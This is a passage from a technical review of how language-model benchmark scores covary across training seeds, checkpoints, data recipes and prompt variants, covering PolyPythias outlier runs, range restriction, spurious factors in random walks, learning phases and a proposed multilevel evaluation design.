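The PolyPythias suite has a real example in its two runs with loss spikes, seeds 3 and 4 of the largest size. van der Wal and colleagues rescaled accuracy on each of four tests to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the ten seeds of each size, then averaged the four scores for each run. The variance of that average depends on the average correlation r between the tests:

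variance of the average = (1 + 3r) / 4

It is 0.25 if the tests are uncorrelated and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. Van der Wal and colleagues report the variances but not the correlations, which can be calculated from the formula. The last column shows what the correlations would be if the reported figures were standard deviations instead of variances.

| Model size | Reported variance | Implied average correlation | If the figures are standard deviations |
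|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| 31M | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 70M | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| 160M | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 410M | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The correlation of 0.97 and the near-perfect factor at the largest size come almost entirely from one run, seed 4, which did badly on everything. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted each run's average score from statistics of its weights. They report a value of −2.80 for seed 4, −0.57 for seed 3 and between 0.29 and 0.49 for the other eight. The ten values sum to zero, so they appear to be the fitted scores. If so, seed 4 alone accounts for about four fifths of the variance. The lowest possible score for one of ten runs on this scale is −3, which occurs when the other nine are identical.

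The four smaller sizes are more interesting because van der Wal and colleagues found no outliers among them. If the tests were unrelated, the average correlation would have a standard deviation of about 0.14 at one size and about 0.07 over all four. The observed average over the four is 0.59, or 0.32 on the less favourable reading. Either value is hard to explain by chance, so this is the best available evidence that abilities rise and fall together across seeds of a language model.

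The cause may still be something narrower than general ability. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy in these smaller models dropped partway through training, a known problem called saturation. If the drop was worse for some seeds, their scores on all four tests would fall together, as in a failed run but less severely. An average correlation of 0.59 also requires that about 60% or more of the variance on a typical test come from real differences between seeds. Since the models are public, anyone could check this by applying Jordan's formula to the models' answers.

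Failed runs belong in a study of everything a training recipe produces, but not in a study of how abilities vary among runs that trained normally. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) removed the same two PolyPythias runs because of their loss spikes. Training loss is a better criterion for exclusion than test scores, because removing runs that score badly also removes some at the low end of the normal range. The safest course is to fix the rule in advance and report the correlations with and without the excluded runs.

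### Accuracy on the line

The relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores is very different across models than across seeds. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models for *Accuracy on the Line*, varying the design, amount of training data, length of training and seed. They plotted each model's two accuracies on a probit scale, which converts an accuracy to a position on the bell curve. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2.

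For many pairs of tests, plotting the models' accuracy on one against their accuracy on the other gave an almost perfectly straight line. Across 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the standard test explained 99.7% of the variance in accuracy on a newly collected version. Changing the length of training or the amount of data moved models along the line but not off it.

Miller and colleagues' study and Jordan's both measure accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. ImageNet accuracy explains 99.6% of the variance in ImageNet-V2 accuracy across the 219 different models in the first study, but less than 1% across Jordan's 1,000 seeds. A factor analysis would find a very strong common factor across the models and almost none across the seeds.

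Both results can be correct because correlations weaken in samples whose members are nearly alike, an effect called range restriction. Suppose a network's score on a new test equals its score on the familiar test plus a deviation specific to that network, and these deviations have a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Sample | Standard deviation on the familiar test | Correlation between the tests |
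|---|---|---|
| Different models | 10 points | 0.995 |
| Seeds of one recipe | 0.2 points | 0.20 |

The same rule relates the tests in both rows. Seeds are much closer together than models. Kishino and colleagues measured how differently networks predict the same 10,000 texts. Two seeds of the largest PolyPythias size differed by about 0.1 bits per byte, while the median difference between randomly chosen models of different types was 2.2.

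A simple theory by Miller and colleagues also gives a reason why seeds might lack a general factor. They consider a classifier that separates two clouds of points with a flat boundary, and new data in which the clouds have moved in a random direction. On the probit scale,

new accuracy = slope × familiar accuracy + deviation

The slope is the same for every classifier. The deviation depends on how closely the classifier's orientation lines up with the direction in which the data move, and with many dimensions it is nearly always small. We can extend the theory to seeds. If all runs of a recipe have almost the same familiar accuracy, only the deviations are left to vary. Scores on two new tests should then be unrelated across seeds if the tests move the data in unrelated directions, and correlated if the directions are similar. Jordan's results fit this pattern, since the only clear correlation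 was between the two sets with many sketches. But the theory covers only very simple classifiers, and no one appears to have tested our extension to seeds.

Range restriction alone doesn't explain McCoy and colleagues' results. On the probit scale, the accuracies of their 100 networks spanned only 0.05 on MNLI but 1.8 on the most variable HANS category. A line would need a slope of about 35 to account for both ranges, so the networks must deviate greatly from any line with a realistic slope. In this case, networks with nearly the same MNLI accuracy differ greatly in something that MNLI doesn't measure.

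Miller and colleagues found exceptions among different models too. In detecting tumours in tissue samples, models with 95% accuracy on images from hospitals seen in training ranged from about 50% to 95% on images from a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation, so seeds weren't the only cause. One possible reason is that images from the same hospital resemble one another, so errors on them tend to occur together and the test has fewer independent questions than images.

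Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) show in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on unfamiliar data can be negatively correlated in real datasets. When they are, researchers who choose models by their accuracy on familiar data will miss the ones that do best on unfamiliar data. A straight-line relation in published results may therefore partly reflect which models researchers kept. Across seeds of BERT, D'Amour and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.07 between performance on MNLI and HANS, which supports neither a positive relation nor a trade-off.

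Psychologists use a formula to correct correlations for range restriction. It estimates what the correlation would be in a more varied sample, assuming the same regression line and the same spread around it. The formula isn't a safe way to compare seeds with models, because that assumption is most of what the comparison is meant to test.

### How many seeds a study needs

The precision of a correlation depends mainly on the number of runs. The usual way to compute a confidence interval, due to Ronald Fisher, is to convert the correlation r to ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(runs − 3). The interval's limits are calculated on that scale and converted back to correlations. If a sample of seeds shows a correlation of 0.5, the 95% intervals are as follows.

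| Runs | Where such a sample exists | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | One PolyPythias size | −0.19 to 0.86 |
| 25 | MultiBERTs | 0.13 to 0.75 |
| 75, with recipe averages subtracted | DataDecide's largest size | 0.26 to 0.68 |
| 100 | McCoy and colleagues' fine-tunings | 0.34 to 0.63 |
| 1,000 | Jordan's ImageNet classifiers | 0.45 to 0.54 |

Ten seeds are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from zero or from the strong correlations found across models. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% probability takes about 29 runs, and detecting one of 0.2 takes about 194. These figures assume roughly normal scores, and a single failed run, such as seed 4, can invalidate them.

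Correcting for unreliability removes a bias but adds no information. Suppose that 25 seeds give a correlation of 0.2 between two tests with reliabilities of 30% and 50%. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.21 to 0.55. The correction widens it to run from −0.55 to 1.42, which includes every possible correlation above −0.55. Uncertainty about the reliabilities themselves would widen it further.

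Researchers also have to test the same network on every task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compares five seeds on standard language tasks, partly to check the belief that seed 42 is lucky. The variance in accuracy was 18.2 on one task and only 0.07 on another, but no seed was consistently better. This is weak evidence against a general factor, because the chance effects of fine-tuning on one task are independent of those on another, even when the seed number is the same.

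Detecting a general factor takes fewer seeds than measuring its loadings, because the average correlation pools all the pairs of tests. With ten seeds and ten unrelated tests, the average of the 45 correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.05, compared with 0.33 for a single correlation. Ten seeds could therefore be enough to show that scores tend to move together, but the loading of each test would still be very uncertain, as would any comparison with loadings across models.

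## Checkpoints of one training run as a population

A correlation between two abilities estimated from ten seeds is very uncertain, and each extra seed requires a whole training run. Checkpoints seem to provide more cases with less computation. One PolyPythias run has 154 of them, and a researcher could give each one the same tests and treat it as a separate network.

The network at step 51,000 is the network at step 50,000 after a little more training, so it keeps nearly all of the earlier one's strengths and weaknesses. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each checkpoint's multiple-choice answers with the same run's final answers. Cohen's kappa reached about 0.5 by step 1,000, stayed there until about step 10,000 and then rose until the end of training. Networks from different seeds have a kappa of only about 0.5 with each other, even at the end. A late checkpoint is therefore more like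 its own run's final network than like a network from another seed, and 154 checkpoints provide much less information than 154 separate runs would.

### Why raw scores mostly measure the amount of training

Nearly every score also rises during training. The scores in this table are invented, and the checkpoints are evenly spaced.

| Checkpoint | Task A | Task B | Gain on A | Gain on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
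| 1 | 20 | 10 | | |
| 2 | 31 | 19 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 | 40 | 31 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 51 | 39 | 11 | 8 |
| 5 | 60 | 51 | 9 | 12 |

The two columns of scores correlate at 0.996 because the network gets better at both tasks over the run. Their first principal component captures 99.8% of the variance and puts the checkpoints in order of training. The gains correlate at −0.98 because in every interval where Task A improves more than usual, Task B improves less. A factor analysis of raw checkpoint scores detects the shared improvement, but it misses the fact that whatever speeds up one task in a given interval slows down the other.

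A shared upward trend isn't even necessary to produce a spurious factor. In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus a random change. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what principal component analysis finds in a large set of variables that wander this way independently of one another. With many steps, and many more variables than steps, the share of the variance that the k-th component captures is

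share = 6 / (π²k²)

The first component captures 61% of the variance and the second 15%, even though the variables are independent. A random walk changes slowly compared with the length of the series, so a few smooth curves can describe most of the variation in the paths. If the variables also drift steadily, the first component is the drift, and the others behave like those of a walk without drift. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein analysed the weights of two image classifiers during training and found that the variances of the components resembled those of a random walk with drift.

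Their formula assumes a huge number of variables, such as a network's weights, but a battery of ten tests has the same problem because chance resemblances don't average out across so few variables. The correlation between two long, unrelated random walks has a standard deviation of about 0.5, compared with 0.1 for 100 independent pairs of scores.

Economists face the same difficulty with series such as prices. Onatski and Wang's *Spurious Factor Analysis* (2021) showed that a few principal components account for nearly all the variation in such data even when they contain no factors, and that the standard criteria for choosing the number of factors still indicate a few. Their *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots* (2024) found a similar effect in series that depend strongly on their past without being pure random walks. *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and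 Nonstationary Variables* (2026) simulates 100 independent variables, only some of them nonstationary, at 100 time points. The first three components seem to account for 38% of the variance, compared with about 11% if every observation were independent.

Parallel analysis, which Haznitrama and colleagues used to count factors across models, wouldn't catch this error in its usual form, because it compares the real data with random data whose rows are independent. For checkpoints, a fairer comparison would use unrelated series that wander and rise as much as the real scores do.

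### Removing the trend

Differencing replaces each score with its gain since the previous checkpoint, as in the last two columns of the table. It removes steady growth but not a shared change of pace. If two tasks both gain 16 points, then 8, 4 and 2, their gains correlate perfectly, even if the only reason is that networks learn fastest at the start. Uneven spacing between checkpoints makes this worse, because the size of a gain then partly reflects the length of the interval. In PolyPythias, the interval is one step at the beginning of training and 1,000 steps later on.

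Differencing also makes noise a bigger problem, because each gain contains the random error of two scores. If the error in each score has a standard deviation of 1 point and the real gains have a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, the reliability of a gain is 0.25 / (0.25 + 2), or 11%. Two such tasks whose real gains correlated perfectly would have a measured correlation of about 0.11. Measuring gains over intervals ten times as long would raise the reliability to about 56% if successive real gains vary independently, but it would leave a tenth as many gains to analyse.

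Differencing is especially likely to hide slow-moving factors. *Estimation and Model Selection in Factor Models with Long Memory* (2026) gives an example from European time series. In the original values, the second component's variance is about 4.7 times the third's, which suggests a real second factor. After differencing, it is only 20% larger than the third's, and the analysis selects a single factor. Similarly, reading and mathematics could have separate factors that develop over tens of thousands of training steps, and differencing might hide them but not the strongest factor.

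Detrending fits a smooth curve to each task's scores and keeps the deviations from it. In the invented example, subtracting a straight line from each task's scores gives a correlation of −0.96, close to the result from the gains. Real learning curves bend, so a straight line leaves their shared bend in the deviations. A very flexible curve can absorb the variation the researcher wants to study.

Detrending doesn't solve the random-walk problem either. Removing a linear trend from each of many independent random walks still leaves a first principal component that captures about 38% of the variance, by a calculation like Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's. More elaborate methods need long series. In the simulations with a mix of variables, the paper's criterion correctly found no factors with at least 600 time points but was less reliable with fewer.

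Comparing several seeds at the same step avoids the trend, because every network has had the same amount of training. Seeds can still differ in how quickly they learn. Suppose the timing of learning varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 200 steps, and scores on two tasks are both rising by 1 point every 100 steps. Each score will then have a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, and the two scores will correlate perfectly. This common factor is real, but it reflects the pace of learning and would disappear once the scores levelled off. Repeating the comparison at several steps can help identify it.

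Repeating the comparison at more steps adds few independent cases, however. A seed that is ahead at step 50,000 is usually still ahead at step 51,000, so ten seeds compared at 100 steps provide much closer to ten independent cases than to 1,000.

### Learning phases

Checkpoint scores show when abilities appear and disappear, even when they are a poor basis for factor analysis. Van der Wal and colleagues ran their eight multiple-choice tests on about 25 checkpoints of each PolyPythias run. Accuracy improved most after about step 1,000, when a model had seen roughly 2 billion tokens. It then fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except the largest, a drop known as saturation, and the smallest models lost the most. Van der Wal and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the drop to a mismatch between the short vectors small models use to represent tokens and the complexity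 of their output layer.

These declines complicate the idea that a general factor across checkpoints is just the amount of training. In a small model, scores that rise together and later fall together would still produce a strong factor. The factor would peak partway through the run, so subtracting a linear trend would leave much of it.

Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict information such as a word's part of speech from a network's internal activity. Across seven kinds of linguistic information, the probes improved rapidly until about step 10,000, and most then levelled off. Van der Wal and colleagues call steps 1,000 to 10,000 an initial learning phase and steps 10,000 to 100,000 a critical one. In a heading, they place most improvements in the critical phase, but in the text below it they place most learning between steps 1,000 and 10,000,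 which fits the probe results better.

The training schedule may help create these phases. The learning rate, which sets how much each batch changes the weights, peaks around step 2,000 and then declines. How much the probes changed between checkpoints roughly followed the learning rate. All the seeds share this schedule, so abilities with no internal connection could still develop at similar times.

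Van der Wal and colleagues also report that the probes' scores followed nearly the same path in small and large models, with an average correlation of 0.99 between sizes, and conclude that small models strongly indicate how larger ones will behave. The correlation pools seven tasks over all checkpoints, so much of it could come from scores improving overall during training and from some tasks being easier at every size. In the invented tasks, series correlate at 0.996 even though their gains move in opposite directions. Correlating the gains would be a stricter test.

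Accuracy alone doesn't show whether different seeds are learning the same thing. Fehlauer and colleagues measured the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between two seeds' next-token predictions on 4,662 tokens of held-out text. They compared five PolyPythias seeds at each of the five model sizes, from the untrained networks to step 128,000. The seeds went through four phases during training.

| Phase | Steps | What the networks learn | Difference between seeds |
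|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Very little, with all tokens about equally likely | Hardly changes |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | How common each token is | Falls sharply |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | How to use the preceding text | Rises sharply |
| Slow reconvergence | From 2,000 | Better use of information from much earlier in the text | Falls slowly in larger models |

The loss falls throughout, so seeds can become less alike while each improves. The smallest models end training about as far apart as they began. Predictions of common words and grammatical words such as "the" converge best, whereas predictions of rare tokens end up further apart than they were at the start. How much seeds of one recipe differ therefore depends heavily on when a researcher compares them. At step 256 they are nearly interchangeable, so a researcher would find little variation in their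 abilities.

Fehlauer and colleagues point out that the rising learning rate in early training may affect the results, and their text sample is small and entirely English. Their five seeds also include seed 3, one of the two runs whose loss spiked at the largest size, which may have made the largest models look less consistent late in training. But the pattern also appeared when models chose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The MultiBERTs models showed the last two phases, but their saved checkpoints start too late to show the first two.

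The phases in what networks learn appear in other designs too. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) analysed 1,418 checkpoints in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. Of these, 1,314 came from 18 models they trained for 4,000 steps each, with six seeds for each of three designs: the transformer, on which most current language models are based, and Mamba and RWKV, which process text differently. The rest came from the Pythia and GPT-2 suites.

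For each checkpoint, Michaelov and colleagues took about 78,000 words in sentences and recorded the probability that the model gave to each word. They then tried to predict the logarithm of this probability from three simple measures:

- how common the word is in the training text
- how often it follows the four words before it
- how similar its meaning is to that of the preceding words

The weights of these measures changed in the same order in every model. First the word's overall frequency became more important. Then its influence declined while that of the preceding four words grew. Finally, both began to level off. At the peak of the first phase, the three measures explained between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The share later fell, but it stayed at 50% or above even in the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters.

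Seeds of the same model were almost indistinguishable, and the timing of the phases varied more between models. Larger Pythia models generally entered the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two GPT-2 models entered them later. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may determine the order of the phases. If so, two runs could have similar factors across their checkpoints just because they learn the same things in the same order from the same kind of text.

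The cases behind the 98% are words at a single checkpoint, though, so the figure describes how a network's predictions vary from word to word. It doesn't show whether scores on mathematics and reading tests would share a factor across checkpoints.

### Does a fact become available to every task at once?

Suppose a network stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France in one place and uses it for every kind of question. Once it learns the fact, we'd expect it to complete "The capital city of France is" and to pick Paris from a list, provided it already understands multiple-choice questions. If each kind of question has its own copy of the fact, the network could learn the copies thousands of steps apart. We therefore have more reason to suspect that two abilities share an internal resource if the network learns them at about the same time than if it learns them far apart.

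A long delay is stronger evidence than simultaneous appearance. Separate copies could appear together if the training text happened to teach both at that point, or if the network was learning rapidly in general. A long delay is harder to reconcile with a single store that every task can use.

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested this prediction on 105 checkpoints of a 7-billion-weight model from OLMo 3, a family of open language models. The checkpoints included 100 from the main pretraining stage, about 14,000 steps apart. They tested 230 facts, on topics such as capital cities, official languages and the instruments that musicians play, and asked about each fact in six formats: completing a sentence, filling in a blank, answering an open question, choosing the right answer, choosing the wrong answer, and judging a statement true or false.

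They counted a fact as learned in a format when the probability of the right answer, averaged over ten wordings and adjusted for guessing, first exceeded 0.6. A model was competent in a format once it had learned at least a quarter of the facts in it. This gives a deadline for each fact in each format:

deadline = the later of (first step at which the model knows the fact in another format, first step at which it is competent in this format)

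For example, the model became competent at multiple choice at about step 99,000. If it could already complete the sentence about Paris by step 80,000, and both tasks draw on a single store of knowledge, it should choose Paris from a list by step 99,000.

Elhelo and colleagues could test 1,031 pairs of a fact and a format, and the model missed the deadline in 47.9% of them. They excluded 175 pairs that missed it because the model had by then lost either the fact in the other formats or its competence in this one. Counting those as failures would raise the figure to about 55%. In a model with 32 billion weights, 50.3% of pairs missed the deadline. That result depends more on the definition of learning, since it fell to 33.5% when the threshold was 0.8 and fewer pairs remained.

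The 52.1% of pairs that met the deadline are weak evidence for a shared store, because many facts may become available in several formats during the same part of training simply as the model improves. One way to estimate this effect would be to pair each fact with the timing of a different, equally common fact and count how often the deadline was still met.

Transfer also depended on the format in which the model first learned a fact. Facts it first learned by completing sentences were available in another format by the deadline 62% to 94% of the time, depending on the other format. Facts it first learned from either kind of multiple-choice question were available by the deadline in formats other than true-or-false only 3% to 42% of the time. One explanation is that choosing from a list requires less knowledge than producing the answer. A single memory that gradually grew stronger could then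 be strong enough for one format long before another, so facts could miss the deadline even if the model didn't store them separately for each format.

Elhelo and colleagues ran a second test that partly addresses this. They modelled the logarithm of the probability of a right answer as a sum:

log-probability = overall average + fact effect + format effect + interaction + noise

A format effect means that some kinds of question are harder than others for every fact. An interaction means that a fact is unusually easy or hard in one format. The interaction was statistically significant at every checkpoint. In the final model it accounted for 23% of the variance, compared with 35% for facts and 3% for formats.

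But a single store could also produce an interaction, because probabilities can't exceed 1. A very well-known fact will have a log-probability near zero in every format, while a weakly known fact might have a probability of 0.5 in one format and 0.05 in another. The gap between formats then varies from fact to fact. It would help to check whether the facts keep the same order, from best known to least known, in each format.

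Experiments on other, fully trained models give more direct evidence for some separation. In a 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, removing a small set of components chosen for one fact about official languages in one format cut accuracy on that fact in that format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. Because the search looked for components with such narrow effects, the result shows that separable parts exist but does not rule out shared ones.

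### Is the order of learning the same in every seed?

If all seeds learn things in the same order, one run's checkpoints can represent other runs of the same recipe. *Start Making Sense(s)*, by Rivière and Trott, provides evidence on this from nine seeds of the smallest PolyPythias model. For ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", they compared the distance between a network's two representations of the word with people's ratings of how related the meanings were.

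All nine seeds improved sharply at similar checkpoints. In each seed, attention, the mechanism a network uses to draw information from earlier words, changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the part of the network that attended most to the helpful word ("marinated") was in the third layer in about half the seeds and in the fourth layer in the rest. So the order and timing of learning can be nearly identical across seeds even when the learned behavior is located in different layers.

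Rivière and Trott write that the seeds use the same sequence of training batches but start from different weights, while van der Wal and colleagues report that the batches differ too. If van der Wal and colleagues are right, data order could also affect which layer takes the role.

The same nine seeds show two abilities appearing at about the same time. Rivière and Trott compared the probability of natural phrases such as "wooden beam" with that of reversed ones such as "beam wooden". The preference for the natural order changed sharply at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, and it predicted performance on ambiguous words much better than the logarithm of the training step did. This suggests a link between the two abilities, but any ability that jumps at about step 1,000 would probably also predict that performance better than a smooth trend. The analysis gave each seed its own average but didn't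 account for the dependence between successive checkpoints.

Other small models also develop consistently across seeds. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) mapped how parts of a 3-million-weight network respond to different kinds of token. Four seeds produced very similar maps throughout training, though the comparison is largely visual.

Consistent timing across seeds makes a training recipe easier to describe, but it makes connections between abilities harder to test. If two abilities appear at step 1,500 in every seed, we can't tell whether one depends on the other or whether the learning rate and the data cause both. When timing varies, a researcher can check whether the seeds that acquire one ability early also acquire the other early.

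PolyPythias may have too few checkpoints early in training to compare when different seeds change. It has none between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so a seed that changed at step 1,100 looks the same as one that changed at step 1,900. Later changes may be easier to compare. Van der Wal and colleagues used statistics of the weights to divide each run into five states, and the 14-million-weight models entered the third state at step 38,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 3,500 steps across seeds. Checkpoints every 1,000 steps are frequent enough to measure differences of that size. However, the states describe the weights, and nobody appears to have tested whether the timing of separate abilities varies together across seeds.

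## Measuring all the levels in one design

Data recipes, seeds and further training all change a network's weights. Prompts don't, so a researcher can add prompts to a study of existing models without training anything.

### What a prompt variant can change

A prompt variant can reword a question, move the instructions, add solved examples or ask for a letter instead of a full answer, but it doesn't change what the network learned in training. So if the network's reading and mathematics scores rise and fall together across prompts, the cause must be how well it uses what it learned or how the researcher marks the answers.

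The way replies are marked can greatly change scores. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) gave ten small models (1 to 7.6 billion weights) five tests under five prompts, one of which asked for step-by-step reasoning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, five of the models averaged 14% under the step-by-step prompt, worse than guessing, and 80% under the other four. The scoring program read the first character of each reply, and the step-by-step replies began with reasoning. When they made the models finish the same replies with a single letter, the average returned to 81%. If that program had marked several tests, all the scores could have fallen sharply under the same prompt, and a factor analysis across prompts would have found a strong general factor caused by the marking.

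Changing only a prompt's wording, order or examples also changes scores, by amounts that vary with the model and the test. Karmakar and Chatterjee report the gap between each model's best and worst prompt, excluding the step-by-step prompt. For Qwen-2.5-3B, the gap was 3 points on judging whether film reviews are positive and 61 points on sorting news stories by topic. For Mistral-7B, it was 50 points on the reviews and 1 point on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. DeepSeek-R1-7B had the largest gap on every test, and removing it lowers the correlation between the gaps on reviews and news stories from 0.57 across all ten models to 0.04. The gaps don't show whether the best prompt for one test is also the best for another, which a factor across prompts requires.

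*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions of eight benchmarks in ways that shouldn't affect the right answer, such as typos, extra characters and paraphrases. For some models, the alterations accounted for up to half of the variance in whether they got a question right. That share includes any randomness in the replies, because each model answered each version only once. Total scores can vary much less. Even at one half, if a model scores 50% and its answers flip independently across questions, its total on a 1,000-question test would have a standard deviation of only about 1.1 points across prompts.

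The real changes were larger. Typos and similar damage to words lowered accuracy on six multiple-choice tests by an average of 6.5 to 9.4 points, depending on the model and counting only the worst alteration for each test. Paraphrases lowered accuracy by 1.2 points or less for seven of the eight models. A set of prompts with many typos would therefore probably produce a general factor, though an uninteresting one that reflects how badly the researcher damaged the text, while a set of paraphrases might produce none.

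Much of the result therefore depends on how the population is defined. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompts as interchangeable only if they share the same task, question content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. Under this rule the wording can vary, but a change of answer format needs its own comparison. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a collection of tests in Finnish, shows why. In one comparison, four models all scored above 60% when they chose an answer by completing a text but close to chance when they had to pick a letter, so the letter version evidently measured something else. Wording also mattered on one reading test, where the average score ranged from 37% to 57% over five wordings, but on many other tasks the wordings gave similar results.

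Prompts can also affect one ability much more than another. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares 12 models under ten prompts. Prompt choice accounted for 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, but at most 15% of the variance in fluency (the number of ideas), since differences between models and between repeated runs accounted for 85%.

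To correlate two tests across prompts, a researcher needs a score on both tests for every prompt. A paraphrase of one mathematics question has no counterpart in a reading test, so each prompt variant has to be a rule that applies to every test, such as "add three solved examples". *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) applies two such rules, substituting synonyms and rearranging the grammar, to three tests. Including the original text, that gives three cases per model, too few for a useful correlation. None of these studies appears to report how different tests vary together across prompts within one model.

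### The same battery for every run

A researcher could fill this gap, and compare the other levels at the same time, by giving every finished run in DataDecide and PolyPythias the same tests, questions and prompt variants. The design below is a proposal.

Degrees of freedom are the number of independent deviations available for estimating a variance. DataDecide has 75 finished runs with 1 billion weights, three seeds for each of 25 recipes. This gives 24 degrees of freedom between recipe averages and 2 × 25 = 50 between seeds within recipes. PolyPythias has ten seeds at each of five sizes, which gives 9 × 5 = 45 between seeds within sizes.

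| Source of variation | DataDecide, 1B | PolyPythias |
|---|---|---|
| Between data recipes | 24 | None (one recipe) |
| Between model sizes | None (one size) | 4 |
| Between seeds of the same recipe and size | 50 | 45 |
| Between 20 prompts, within one run | 19 | 19 |

DataDecide varies the data at a fixed size and PolyPythias varies the size with fixed data, so the suites complement each other. Five sizes are too few to estimate a factor structure between sizes, but enough to see whether the structure across seeds changes with size.

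The 19 degrees of freedom for prompts can overstate how many independent ways the scores vary. For example, five ways of introducing a question, with or without solved examples and in two layouts, make 20 prompts. If the effects of these three choices add up, the scores can vary across prompts in only 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 independent ways. Twenty separately designed prompts would be better than 20 combinations of a few choices.

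The design needs a modest amount of computing. Its 125 runs, nine tests and 20 prompts make 22,500 evaluations. Romanou and colleagues' evaluations each took 5 to 15 minutes on one chip, for models with 4 billion to 70 billion weights. At five minutes each, the design would take about 1,900 chip-hours, and models with at most 1 billion weights should be faster.

Choosing the tests is harder. Magnusson and colleagues used ten multiple-choice tests, and their models did better than a trivial strategy on all but BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Two of the remaining nine are the easy and hard parts of one science collection, ARC. Only MMLU includes mathematics, so a study of reading and mathematics would need another test, perhaps of simple arithmetic.

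Researchers can screen tests before running the full design, because the last few checkpoints of a single run can indicate which tests will vary most between seeds. *Signal and Noise* (2025) compares these two kinds of variation across benchmarks. Variation between the last checkpoints accounted for 82% of the differences in variation due to starting weights and 86% of those due to data order. Some of the variation between seeds will be noise from individual questions, so researchers still have to check reliability on the full set of runs.

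### Estimating one covariance matrix per level

The calculation for DataDecide starts with each run's average score on each test over all 20 prompts. With only one prompt, a seed that did badly with that kind of prompt on every test would seem to have lower general ability.

The researcher then calculates two matrices. The within-recipe matrix W uses each run's deviation from its recipe's average. For every pair of tests, the researcher multiplies the two deviations, sums the products over all 75 runs, and divides by 50. The between-recipe matrix B uses each recipe average's deviation from the overall average. The researcher again multiplies the deviations for every pair of tests, sums the products over the 25 recipes, multiplies by 3 (the number of seeds per recipe), and divides by 24.

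B also contains variation between seeds, because three seeds don't average out completely. On average,

W = seed covariance + noise

B = seed covariance + noise + 3 × recipe covariance

so the recipe covariance is (B − W)/3. In this invented example, the two tests have equal variances.

| Matrix | Variance of each test | Covariance of the two tests | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within recipes, W | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
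| Between recipes, B | 13 | 9.8 | 0.75 |
| Recipes alone, (B − W)/3 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.80 |

Subtracting W removes the test noise along with the seed differences, so the recipe matrix needs no separate noise correction. The matrix can still have negative variances or correlations above 1, especially for tests on which recipes hardly differ. Multilevel factor analysis avoids this by fitting factor models to both levels at once and ruling out impossible values, but 25 recipes is a small sample for it.

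The seed matrix needs correction because noise inflates the variances in W but not the covariances between tests. The researcher can split each test's questions into two random halves and calculate the covariance between the halves across seeds. Noise from individual questions is independent between halves, so this covariance estimates the variance that comes from real differences between seeds. If this estimate is 0.4 for both tests in the example, the corrected correlation across seeds is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5.

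*AI Cartography* treats a model's uneven performance across benchmarks as error when the aim is to rank models by their average score, but in a study of factors, that unevenness is part of what the researcher wants to explain.

The prompt matrix is simpler to calculate. For each run, the researcher takes the scores under the 20 prompts, subtracts the run's average on each test and calculates the covariances, again using half-tests to correct for noise. Averaging over 75 runs makes the matrix more stable, but the result still depends on the choice of prompts because all the runs saw the same 20.

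The researcher then fits a separate factor model at each level. Parallel analysis can help decide how many factors to keep, provided the random data have the same nested layout of recipes and seeds. The researcher can compare the loadings across levels with the congruence coefficient and the test of equal loadings. Simulating runs from a single shared set of loadings, with the same number of recipes, seeds and questions, shows how far the congruence coefficient falls by chance and so provides a reference value. The researcher can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole recipes, each with all three of its seeds.

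This design can detect large differences between levels but not moderate ones. If two tests correlate at 0.8 between recipes and 0.2 between seeds, the gap is about 3.5 standard errors on Fisher's scale. If the correlations are 0.8 and 0.6, the gap is about 1.6 standard errors, too small to rule out chance. Correcting for noise adds uncertainty to both comparisons, and averaging over all the pairs of tests reduces it.

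### The cost of pooling and of weak models

Pooling the seeds of 25 recipes assumes that abilities vary together in the same way in every recipe. Each recipe has only two degrees of freedom, far too few to check this assumption within a single recipe. A researcher could split the recipes into two groups, such as those with and without heavy filtering, and compare the groups' matrices, though each matrix would have only about 25 degrees of freedom.

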